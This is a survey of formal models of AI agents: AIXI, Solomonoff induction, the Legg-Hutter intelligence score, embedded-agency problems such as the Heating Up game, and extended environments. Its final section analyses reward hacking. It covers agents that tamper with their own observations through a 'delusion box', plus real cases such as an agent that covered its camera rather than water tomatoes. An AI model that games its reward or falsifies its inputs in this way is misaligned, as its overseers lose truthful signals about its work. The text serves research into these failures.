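# Formal models of agents that act to change their environment, beyond observations and rewards

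## The standard model: actions, observations and rewards

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information and acts to achieve a goal. A formal model of an agent specifies mathematically what the agent can do, what it can learn about its surroundings and what counts as success. The leading general model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and acts to maximize its expected reward.

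AIXI is separate from the world it acts on. It sends actions, receives observations and rewards, and has no other contact with that world. A robot, an animal or a program on a server, by contrast, is part of the world, runs on its matter and energy, and can change or destroy itself by acting. Several researchers have therefore proposed other models. Some give the agent goals about the state of the world instead of a reward signal. Others let the environment store or compute the agent, have the agent predict its own actions, or leave open where the agent ends and the environment begins. Most of these proposals modify part of the standard model, so this section defines that model first.

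### The exchange between agent and environment

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ, a symbol from a finite set such as left, right, forwards and backwards. The environment returns a percept eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number that indicates how well things are going for the agent. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives a toy set of four percepts: cold with reward 0, warm with reward 1, hot with reward 0.3 and roasting with reward 0.

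The history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. A percept may depend on the entire past but not on the agent's later actions, a condition the literature calls chronological. The model does not require situations to recur.

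Hutter modelled the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from agent to environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a working tape that the other can neither read nor write. The two sides are symmetric except for the reward. Hutter justified this difference on practical grounds, saying that humans will eventually be the environment with which the system communicates, and that they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

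Legg and Hutter communicate the goal to the agent through a numerical reward signal. They reason that building a goal into the agent would restrict it to that one goal, while explaining the goal in language would require an agent that already understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems. They concede that the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

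Maximising reward also requires a decision about how to count rewards over time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. One agent always acts at random. Another outputs 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and acts at random from then on. The random agent does better early, the other does better in the middle, and in the long run they do equally well. To rank them, a theorist has to choose a horizon m beyond which rewards do not count, a discount that shrinks later rewards, or a cap on the total reward an environment can give.

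### Solomonoff's prediction problem

If the agent knew the environment's rule, it could calculate which actions to take. Hutter studied an agent that does not know the rule, building on a simpler problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, in which the agent only watches. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) restates Solomonoff's problem. An environment, which may be any computable process, emits one bit per turn, and before each bit the predictor must give the probability that it will be a 1. Because the designer of a predictor for one known environment could write in the answers beforehand, the score is a weighted average over all computable environments.

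Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments. Solomonoff's weights favour simple ones. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. One way to see where the number comes from is to take a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and fill its input tape by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of ℓ bits then turns up with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior ξ(x) is the probability that the output of this machine begins with the string x:

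ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for simplicity with a question like those in intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule "add two" and the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48. The next term is 10 under the first rule and 58 under the second. The universal prior gives both rules some weight, but far more to the one with the shorter program.

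Solomonoff induction means predicting with this prior. After each bit, the predictor discards all programs whose output disagrees with the bits observed so far, and it forecasts the next bit from the weight of the remaining programs. Solomonoff proved that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable distribution μ generates the data. Hutter restates the bound behind this result, which is that the expected sum over infinite time of the squared differences between ξ's forecasts and the true probabilities stays below ½ ln 2 · K(μ), apart from a constant. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The result also covers random processes such as tosses of a fair coin, because a short program can compute the probabilities even though no program can print a typical sequence of tosses.

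The universal prior ξ is a semimeasure, which is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards ξ(x) but not towards ξ(x0) or ξ(x1), so ξ(x0) and ξ(x1) add up to less than ξ(x). *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a semimeasure as a function that assigns every string x a non-negative number ν(x) at least as large as the sum of ν over all one-symbol extensions of x. In their setting, the empty string gets at most 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that ν(x) stands for the probability of a sequence that begins with x, not the probability of x on its own. If ν(x) is 0.5, ν(x0) is 0.3 and ν(x1) is 0.15, the missing 0.05 is the probability that nothing follows x.

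Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, and say their results don't depend on the choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also mentions the death interpretation. The interpretation matters more once an agent cares about reward. In Leike and Hutter's definition of value, the missing probability contributes nothing, so when rewards are between 0 and 1, an ending has the same value as receiving reward 0 forever.

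### From prediction to interaction

Hutter added an output channel. The candidate environments are now programs q that take the agent's actions as input and return percepts, and their weights are again 2^−ℓ(q). The prior over interactions is

ξ(e₁…eₜ given a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over the programs q that return e₁…eₜ when fed a₁…aₜ.

This formula assigns probabilities to percepts only. Actions enter as inputs, and the agent has no beliefs about what it will itself do.

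Hutter reached the action rule in two moves. He first wrote down the best policy for a known environment μ, which he described as ordinary sequential decision theory with nothing new in it. Then he replaced μ, which a real agent would not know, with ξ. At step k, after history h, AIXI takes the action aₖ that attains the outermost maximum in

max_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ given h and aₖ…aₘ).

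The expression is easiest to read from the right. At the last step m, the agent knows everything that has happened and picks the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it averages over the percepts that might follow each action, assuming it will choose well after each percept, and picks the action with the best average. It repeats this process back to the present step to find its current action. The agent maximises the sum of rewards up to the horizon because the next reward alone can be a poor guide. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that looked only one move ahead would play very badly.

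Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, because an agent gets direct evidence only about the consequences of the actions it takes, while a predictor receives the same data whatever it forecasts.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two candidate environments, A and B, whose shortest programs have 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to sum to one. Scaling does not affect which action comes out best. The agent can go left or right, and each percept is a reward of 0 or 1. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and going right does so with probability 1/4. In B, these probabilities are swapped.

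| | Weight at the start | Chance of reward, left | Chance of reward, right | Weight after left pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Environment B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Mixture at the start | | 7/12 | 5/12 | |
| Mixture after left pays 0 | | 9/20 | 11/20 | |

At the start, going left has an expected reward of 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 7/12, against 5/12 for going right. The agent goes left and receives 0. It then updates its weights by Bayes' rule, which Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes as multiplying each candidate's old weight by the probability of the percept under that candidate and dividing by its probability under the whole mixture. Under the mixture, the probability of receiving 0 was 5/12. The weight of A therefore falls to 2/3 · (1/4) ÷ (5/12) = 2/5, and B's rises to 3/5. Going right is now worth 11/20 and going left 9/20, so the agent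 goes right.

The rule alternates between maximising and averaging so that later actions can depend on earlier rewards. In the same example, with two steps to go, the best plan that fixes both actions in advance is to choose left twice, which is worth 7/12 + 7/12 = 28/24. A plan that starts with left and lets the second action depend on the first reward is worth 29/24. Soares summarises AIXI as comparing fixed sequences of actions, a handy shorthand that leaves out this extra 1/24. AIXI performs the same calculation as the toy agent, with every computable environment in place of A and B.

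### The Legg-Hutter score

The ingredients of AIXI also yield a measure of intelligence for any other agent. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over computable environments μ,

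where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. They require that no environment pays more than 1 in total, which keeps the sum finite and removes the need for a separate discount.

An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low. It has a high value in the environment that represents chess, but that environment carries little weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue does poorly in the rest. A simple learner that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and mostly repeats the best one, scores higher than the random agent. A version that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still, and AIXI has the highest score of all.

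Researchers still use the score as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to give some formal grounding to two loose terms. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a yardstick for ASI, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They place AGI and ASI on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end. Nobody has measured where any system falls on this continuum, and the authors say they do not use the score literally. They take it as a reason to think that intelligence comes in degrees and has an upper limit that theorists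 can define.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Hutter showed that no agent could, using a pair of environments in which the first action determines all the rewards. In one, action 1 leads to reward 1 forever and action 0 to reward 0 forever; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two. Hutter nevertheless expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, but he left this unproven.

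Later results have weakened the case for that expectation. One early argument was that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this means no other agent can receive more reward in some environment without receiving less in another. The same work points out that this guarantees little in any given environment, since nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI when a system with built-in knowledge of driving was available. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, they construct an environment that runs normally until the two first act differently, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival a reward of 0.

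Their other main result concerns the choice of universal Turing machine, which affects program lengths. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, but there is no such guarantee for action. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter build a universal prior that puts heavy weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. An agent that follows π never sees evidence against this penalty, so its belief in the penalty never weakens, and it deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following π. In a task that gives reward 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

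The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the machine is chosen to suit it, and an AIXI built on one machine can score near the minimum on another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also shows that a policy has the maximal score exactly when it is optimal under the prior that defines the score, so the score is not independent evidence in AIXI's favor. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. A result about prediction still holds. As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward it will get from that policy converges to the true value, but it need not learn the value of actions it never tries.

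AIXI is also uncomputable, because carrying out its rule would require determining, for every candidate environment, whether that environment will ever produce the next percept. Hutter described an approximation that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. It takes about t · 2^l steps per cycle, which is still far too many for practical use.

All the learning results assume realizability, which means that the process generating the data is among the agent's hypotheses. Aslanides calls this the only strong assumption in the Bayesian set-up. It matters because Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts with a weight of zero stays there. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment. They would cover every physical process if a Turing machine can simulate any such process with finite resources,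 which Genewein and colleagues regard as a widely accepted conjecture. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI, or a second agent like it, falls outside its hypotheses.

### The assumptions of the model

The standard model rests on six assumptions, several of which critics such as Soares reject for any agent that is part of its world.

1. The channels are fixed. The agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment influences the agent only through percepts. Soares compares the channels to two slits in an otherwise complete separation.
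2. Agent and environment take turns. Each percept answers one action, and the environment waits while the agent works out the next.
3. Reward is part of the input. The agent's goal is a sum of numbers that it receives, which is enough to express every goal if Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is right.
4. The agent's computation happens elsewhere and costs nothing. It draws no time, memory or energy from the environment and leaves no trace there.
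5. The environment cannot alter the policy. Wyeth and Hutter liken AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player.
6. The true environment is among the hypotheses, and the agent gives it a positive weight from the start.

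## The Heating Up game and what the standard model leaves out

Physical computers give off heat when they calculate, and the standard model leaves this out. Soares built a small decision problem, the Heating Up game, around this omission. An agent faces a box of ten prizes that allows each agent to take one. Action P takes a single prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires reversing a hash, which means recovering the input of a scrambling function from its output. This takes a great deal of computing. If the box's thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys itself and the prizes. The reward is therefore 1 for P and 10 for X if the agent stays cool, and 0 for either action if it overheats.

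### Why no standard environment expresses the game

To put the game into the standard model, a theorist must write an environment that gives these rewards. Suppose any of four programs might play.

| Program | Action sent | Heat | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize immediately | P | Low | 1 |
| Works on the hash, gives up, takes one prize | P | High | 0 |
| Reverses the hash and cracks the box | X | High | 0 |
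| Does the same on hardware that stays cool | X | Low | 10 |

The top two programs send the same action after the same history. The environment receives only these actions from them, so it must give both programs the same reward, or the same chance of each reward. It therefore cannot implement the game, which requires a reward of 1 for one program and 0 for the other. Redescribing the agent does not help, because the standard model represents an agent only by its policy, which has no running time or temperature. In this model, heat is part of neither the agent nor the environment.

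Assuming that X always overheats the agent, and fixing its reward at 0, would ignore part of the problem, which is whether a clever agent could compute X without getting too hot. Soares notes that the answer depends on the particular environment and the agent's hardware. Making heat part of the action, so that the agent sends pairs such as "X, cool", also fails. A policy can be any function from histories to actions, so every agent could send "X, cool" and collect ten prizes. The agent would then be choosing its heat directly, although in the game heat is a by-product of choosing an action.

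In an earlier post, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares considered what would happen if an agent designed for the standard model played such a game anyway. A robot called Rob plays against an opponent called Omega. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0, but Rob can find the exploit only through heavy computation. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects exactly when Rob heats up, so Rob should cooperate without calculating and get 2.

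Suppose Rob runs AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI. It works through a vast number of candidate programs in every cycle, whatever action it chooses, and it cannot consider pausing. Rob therefore runs hot and gets 1. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) described AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same time and space limits. Soares argues that this no longer holds once the computer running AIXItl is part of the game.

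Some readers of the post thought the test was unfair, since people cannot stop their brains from emitting heat either. One commenter replied that a person could sit in a bathtub of ice water. Another suggested that Rob could run hot in every round while mostly cooperating, so that his temperature would carry no information. This might work against an opponent that adapts, but Omega has committed to defecting against a hot player.

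Besides heat, the standard model omits other outputs, such as the agent's own program. In a second game from the same post, Omega trades cargo worth $100 for cargo worth $1 only if the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer contain a simple, readable commitment to the trade. A short hand-written program can meet this condition. AIXItl cannot, however long it trains, because it writes to only one output register. Connecting its output to its program memory would let it rewrite itself, but the known results about AIXItl would not carry over to whatever program it wrote.

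### Could the agent observe its own heat?

When Soares presented the Heating Up game on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that it might fit the standard model. A designer could attach heat sensors to the computer and add their readings to the agent's observations. The agent could then learn from experience which actions go with which temperatures. On this view, facts about how the agent is embedded in its environment can be treated as part of its input.

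Soares replied that the Legg-Hutter score still cannot represent the game, because there is no heat channel from the agent to the environment. An agent with a high score might do well if such a channel were added, but this is not guaranteed, because the game breaks an assumption behind the results about such agents. AIXItl would almost certainly fail because it cannot consider limiting its computation for a few steps.

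The reply seems right about AIXItl. Sensors give the agent information about the box, but they don't add the missing influence of its computation on the box. In every hypothesis AIXItl considers, the temperature depends on the actions it has sent, so it could learn that the room is always hot but could not represent the possibility that thinking less would cool the room. The objection is stronger against the broader claim that such agents can learn nothing about their own bodies. In the discussion of the earlier post, commenters on both sides accepted that AIXI could notice a machine that behaves like itself and predict what would happen if someone altered it. They disagreed about whether AIXI could use this knowledge, given that it plans as though its future actions did not depend on that machine.

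Another commenter proposed removing the action channel and letting the agent influence the world only through the side effects of its computation. Soares answered that AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff inductor, which would run all its hypotheses every turn and then do nothing, so it would never learn to manage those side effects.

### Naturalized induction

Soares draws two open problems from these difficulties. One, naturalized induction, is the problem of learning about a universe that contains and computes the learner. Solomonoff's version of induction needed a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment, all of which are harder to define for an embedded learner.

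Testing a learner against all computable environments would be strange, since almost none of them contain the learner. A theorist could keep only the environments that embed the learner's algorithm, but would then have to define what it means for one program to embed another, which has proved hard to formalize. The definition must also locate the learner within each environment, because no input tape marks where it is. The set of environments must also include the real universe. The Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but scientists once thought the world was Newtonian, and Soares wants a definition of the set that does not depend on current physics being correct.

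It is unclear how to score an embedded predictor, because it might build new sensors or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict. A robot that covered its own camera would forecast every later image correctly, and it is hard to say whether that should count as success. The weights on possible worlds should favor simple ones, but program length no longer measures simplicity if the worlds are not programs.

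Solomonoff's solution works by being larger than the environment, so it does not transfer to a physical inductor, which would need limits. Suppose the inductor considers only programs shorter than 10 bits and runs each for at most 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a thousand such programs, so one turn can take about a million steps. The universe that computes the inductor has to carry out all those steps, so it far exceeds the 1,000-step limit and is excluded from the hypotheses. Soares concludes that the inductor gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit to a million steps does not help, since a turn could then take about a billion.

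This argument rules out only exact models of the universe. A hypothesis only has to reproduce the percepts, so if the inductor's computing never affects what it observes, a fast program that leaves the inductor out can predict just as well. In the Heating Up game, the computing does affect the observations. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that Bayesian prediction keeps some guarantees even when the truth is not among the hypotheses. The predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting weight. For instance, a hypothesis that starts with weight 1/8 can do better than the predictor by at most 3 bits in total. But the weights may oscillate forever, and the probabilities may be badly calibrated.

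### Naturalized interaction

Naturalized interaction is the problem of learning about and manipulating the universe that contains the agent in order to reach goals. A solution needs the same set of possible worlds, weighted by simplicity, and the same way of locating the agent in each. It also needs a definition of what the agent could have done. AIXI needs no separate definition, because it can feed any sequence of actions to a candidate environment and compute the result. But a deterministic agent that is part of a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so a solution has to define what would have happened if that part of the world had produced a different output.

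Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, and calculating the expected value of taking the $5 involves dividing zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it looks for proofs about how much each action would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

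1. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because in logic a false condition implies anything and the agent does not take the $10.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

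Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its own action often does not help, because the same reasoning can apply within the cases it considers likely. Forcing it to occasionally try each action works better, though still imperfectly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. One unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but a regular policy of stealing would lose the agent the job, so random trials would mislead it.

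The score is the last thing to define. Legg and Hutter add up rewards, which are part of what the agent observes, so an agent can score well by taking control of its input channel. Soares argues that the score should depend on what happens in the world. That requires finding the things the goal refers to, such as diamonds, in a model that may describe the world in quite different terms. He calls this difficulty ontology identification.

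### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) changes a different part of the standard model. A standard environment computes the next percept from the history alone, but the paper's extended environments also use the agent's policy, so they can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations. The agent is still an ordinary policy, so researchers can run existing learning programs in these environments. Simulating the agent is not equivalent to rewinding a standard environment to see what the agent does on another path, because after a rewind the agent would remember the first path.

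In one example, Tempting Button, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing a button gives a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives −1. In a room without a button, the agent's action has no effect, and the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button. It gives −1 if the agent would push and 1 if it would not. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

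Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, repeating the test with five random seeds.

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Always pushes (calculated) | −0.5 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Pushes at random half the time (calculated) | 0 |
| Never pushes (calculated) | 0.5 |

All four agents did worse than one that tosses a coin, and three of them pushed nearly every button. This is probably because each push brings an immediate reward, while the penalties come in other rooms, where the agent's actions make no difference. An agent could connect its pushes to the penalties by working out what it would do if there were a button.

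The same idea gives a variant of the Legg-Hutter score that sums over extended environments. Alexander and colleagues prove that this variant can distinguish agents that the original score cannot. For example, one agent always chooses action a, and another also chooses a except after a history in which it has already chosen b. Neither ever chooses b, so they behave identically in practice. But an extended environment can simulate each agent after that impossible history and reward only the first.

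They also tested a modification called a reality check, in which the agent compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If they all match, it behaves normally. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. This does not change the agent's behavior in a standard environment, because the actions in a real history always match.

The test used two extended versions of CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One version penalised the agent whenever it acted differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. The other compared it with a copy that had half its learning rate. DQN and PPO ran for 10,000 episodes in each version, with ten repetitions, and the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

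They regard the check as a form of self-reflection, but their own explanation suggests that it helps by making the agent's hypothetical behavior trivial, which does not require the agent to understand that behavior. A history in which all rewards were zero soon stops matching what the agent would have done, so the simulated copy freezes on its first action. From then on, the environment rewards only that action, which is easy to learn. Whether the check raises the overall score depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, as many results about the original Legg-Hutter score do.

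Extended environments let the reward depend on facts about the agent that its actions do not reveal, as in the Heating Up game, but they leave out the heat from the agent's computation. Programs that take one prize have the same policy whether or not they first work on the hash, and the definition requires a computable extended environment to return the same percept for every program that computes a given policy. In the researchers' software library, an environment receives the agent's code and could in principle time a copy of it. But the copy would run as part of the environment, so its running time would not indicate how hot the original had become.

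### Choosing a program and paying for its computation

An older approach in decision theory does distinguish between programs with the same policy. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, have the decision maker choose a Turing machine instead of an action. The utility depends on the machine's output and its complexity, which can represent running time, memory use or any other drawback of the computation. The Heating Up game fits this model easily. The utility is 1 for a machine that outputs P and 10 for one that outputs X, provided the machine's heat stays below the limit, and 0 otherwise.

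In a similar example of their own, a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits, and opening it is worth 10. A machine that runs for more than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, loses 10, so trying all 2⁴⁰ combinations is not worthwhile. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the search to 2²⁰ combinations. Those digits are therefore valuable, even though they carry no information about what is in the safe.

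The decision maker may also be uncertain how long a machine will run. But a companion paper, *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), acknowledges that the framework ignores the computation needed to work out which machine is best. In the Heating Up game, this computation would also give off heat, but the framework counts only the chosen machine's computation and treats the chooser as outside the world.

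### Four groups of problems

In their survey, Demski and Garrabrant describe the two kinds of agent through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. They call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they sort Emmy's problems into four groups.

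Decision theory covers how to choose an action when the world is not simply a function of that action. It includes the five-and-ten problem and worlds that contain copies of the agent or accurate predictions of it. Embedded world-models are models of a world that contains the agent and is larger than it. The problems here include naturalized induction, uncertainty about logical facts that the agent has not had time to work out, and what to do when a goal turns out to use the wrong description of reality.

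Robust delegation concerns agents that improve themselves or build successors. The original agent has to ensure that a more intelligent successor will keep pursuing the original's goals, and the successor has to work out what those goals were. Subsystem alignment deals with conflict between parts of a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world might create a part whose only goal is to make money, and that part might propose plans that make more money by destroying the world.

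Demski and Garrabrant regard these as aspects of one problem. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has a well-defined output channel.

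## Agents that can change their own inputs: the delusion box

One of Soares's objections to the Legg-Hutter score is that an agent can raise it by taking control of its own input channel. Suppose a robot receives reward when its camera shows a tidy room. It can tidy the room or tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four agents modelled on AIXI this kind of control and worked out which would use it. They then let the environment rewrite the agents' code, so that even an agent with perfect control of its reward could still lose its original code.

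### The construction

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. The box applies a function d to every observation, so when the inner environment sends oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). The agent chooses d, because each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The taped photograph corresponds to a function that returns the same picture whatever its input.

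This construction stays within the standard model because the box and the inner environment together form one computable environment, which AIXI's hypotheses already cover. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two components. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as each argument requires.

Other researchers have built simpler versions. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a judge gives an inner reward of 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing, but the agent sees only what its sensor reports. If it alters the sensor to always report 1, it observes a reward of 1 even when it loses. In Aslanides's grid world, a simulated board on which the agent moves from tile to tile, one tile lets the agent replace all its later rewards with the largest number the software can safely handle,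 about 10¹⁶. Learning programs do find such shortcuts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

### Four agents

The four agents choose actions as AIXI does, by looking ahead and maximizing an expected sum, but they differ in what they add up. A utility function u scores every history, and a horizon function w sets how much the score at each future step counts. The prior ρ(h) is the total weight of all environments that would have produced the history h.

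| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
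| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out environments | Only the step exactly m steps ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. The goal-seeking agent has a built-in goal and needs no reward signal, but the goal is still a condition on its observations and can be met only once.

### When the reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, and on r, the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it.

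1. If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. Trying is therefore worth at least P.
2. If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, it gets at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most P·r + (1 − P).
3. The agent is certain to use the box once P > P·r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

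With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. With r = 0.9, it rises to about 0.91, because an agent that already does well has less to gain from the box. These thresholds are upper bounds, because step 2 assumes that a world without a box would give the maximum reward. If the agent instead expects 0.5 from leaving the box alone, whether or not the box exists, and 0 from a failed attempt to use it, the agent switches once P exceeds 0.5.

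Ring and Orseau compare this behavior to human drug use. Unlike a drug user, though, the agent has to falsify only the part of the observation that carries the reward. It can let everything else through, so it still sees the world clearly and reasons as well as before.

### The goal-seeker and the predictor

Replacing the reward signal with a built-in goal does not solve the problem if the goal refers to observations. Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge. Building one takes ten steps, but the box can produce the right observations in three. Each step of delay halves the utility, so building is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻³, where P is the agent's probability that the box will work. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. The more steps the real task takes beyond the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, the less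 confident the agent needs to be that the box will work.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict, like the robot that covers its own camera so that it can forecast every image. A Solomonoff-style predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on an environment q, which is about ten errors for an environment with a weight of 1/1,000. The environments that contain a box have a greater combined weight than the true environment, so the agent becomes convinced that a box exists before it learns how the inner environment works. Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence.

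Unlike the reward-seeker, both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening in the inner environment.

### The knowledge-seeker

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments, and output it has programmed itself rules out very little. Suppose the environments with a box have a total weight of 1/8, and the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000. Every environment with a box predicts the output of the agent's own program equally well, so watching that output can never lower ρ(h) below 1/8. Observations from the inner environment can lower it towards 1/1,000, so the agent prefers to leave the box alone. Orseau explained this informally in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that an agent cannot fake new knowledge because it already knows whatever it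 would plant.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, and they argue this for a version that already knows the true environment. The conclusion also depends on whether programs in the box can generate random observations, which would give the agent an endless supply of surprises. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that if they cannot, the agent may prefer the real environment. Orseau acknowledges a related defect in the original agent, which works properly only in deterministic environments. It may mistake noise for information and watch static on an untuned television forever, which Orseau says could count as self-delusion. With Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, he later developed a version for computable random environments that does not have this defect.

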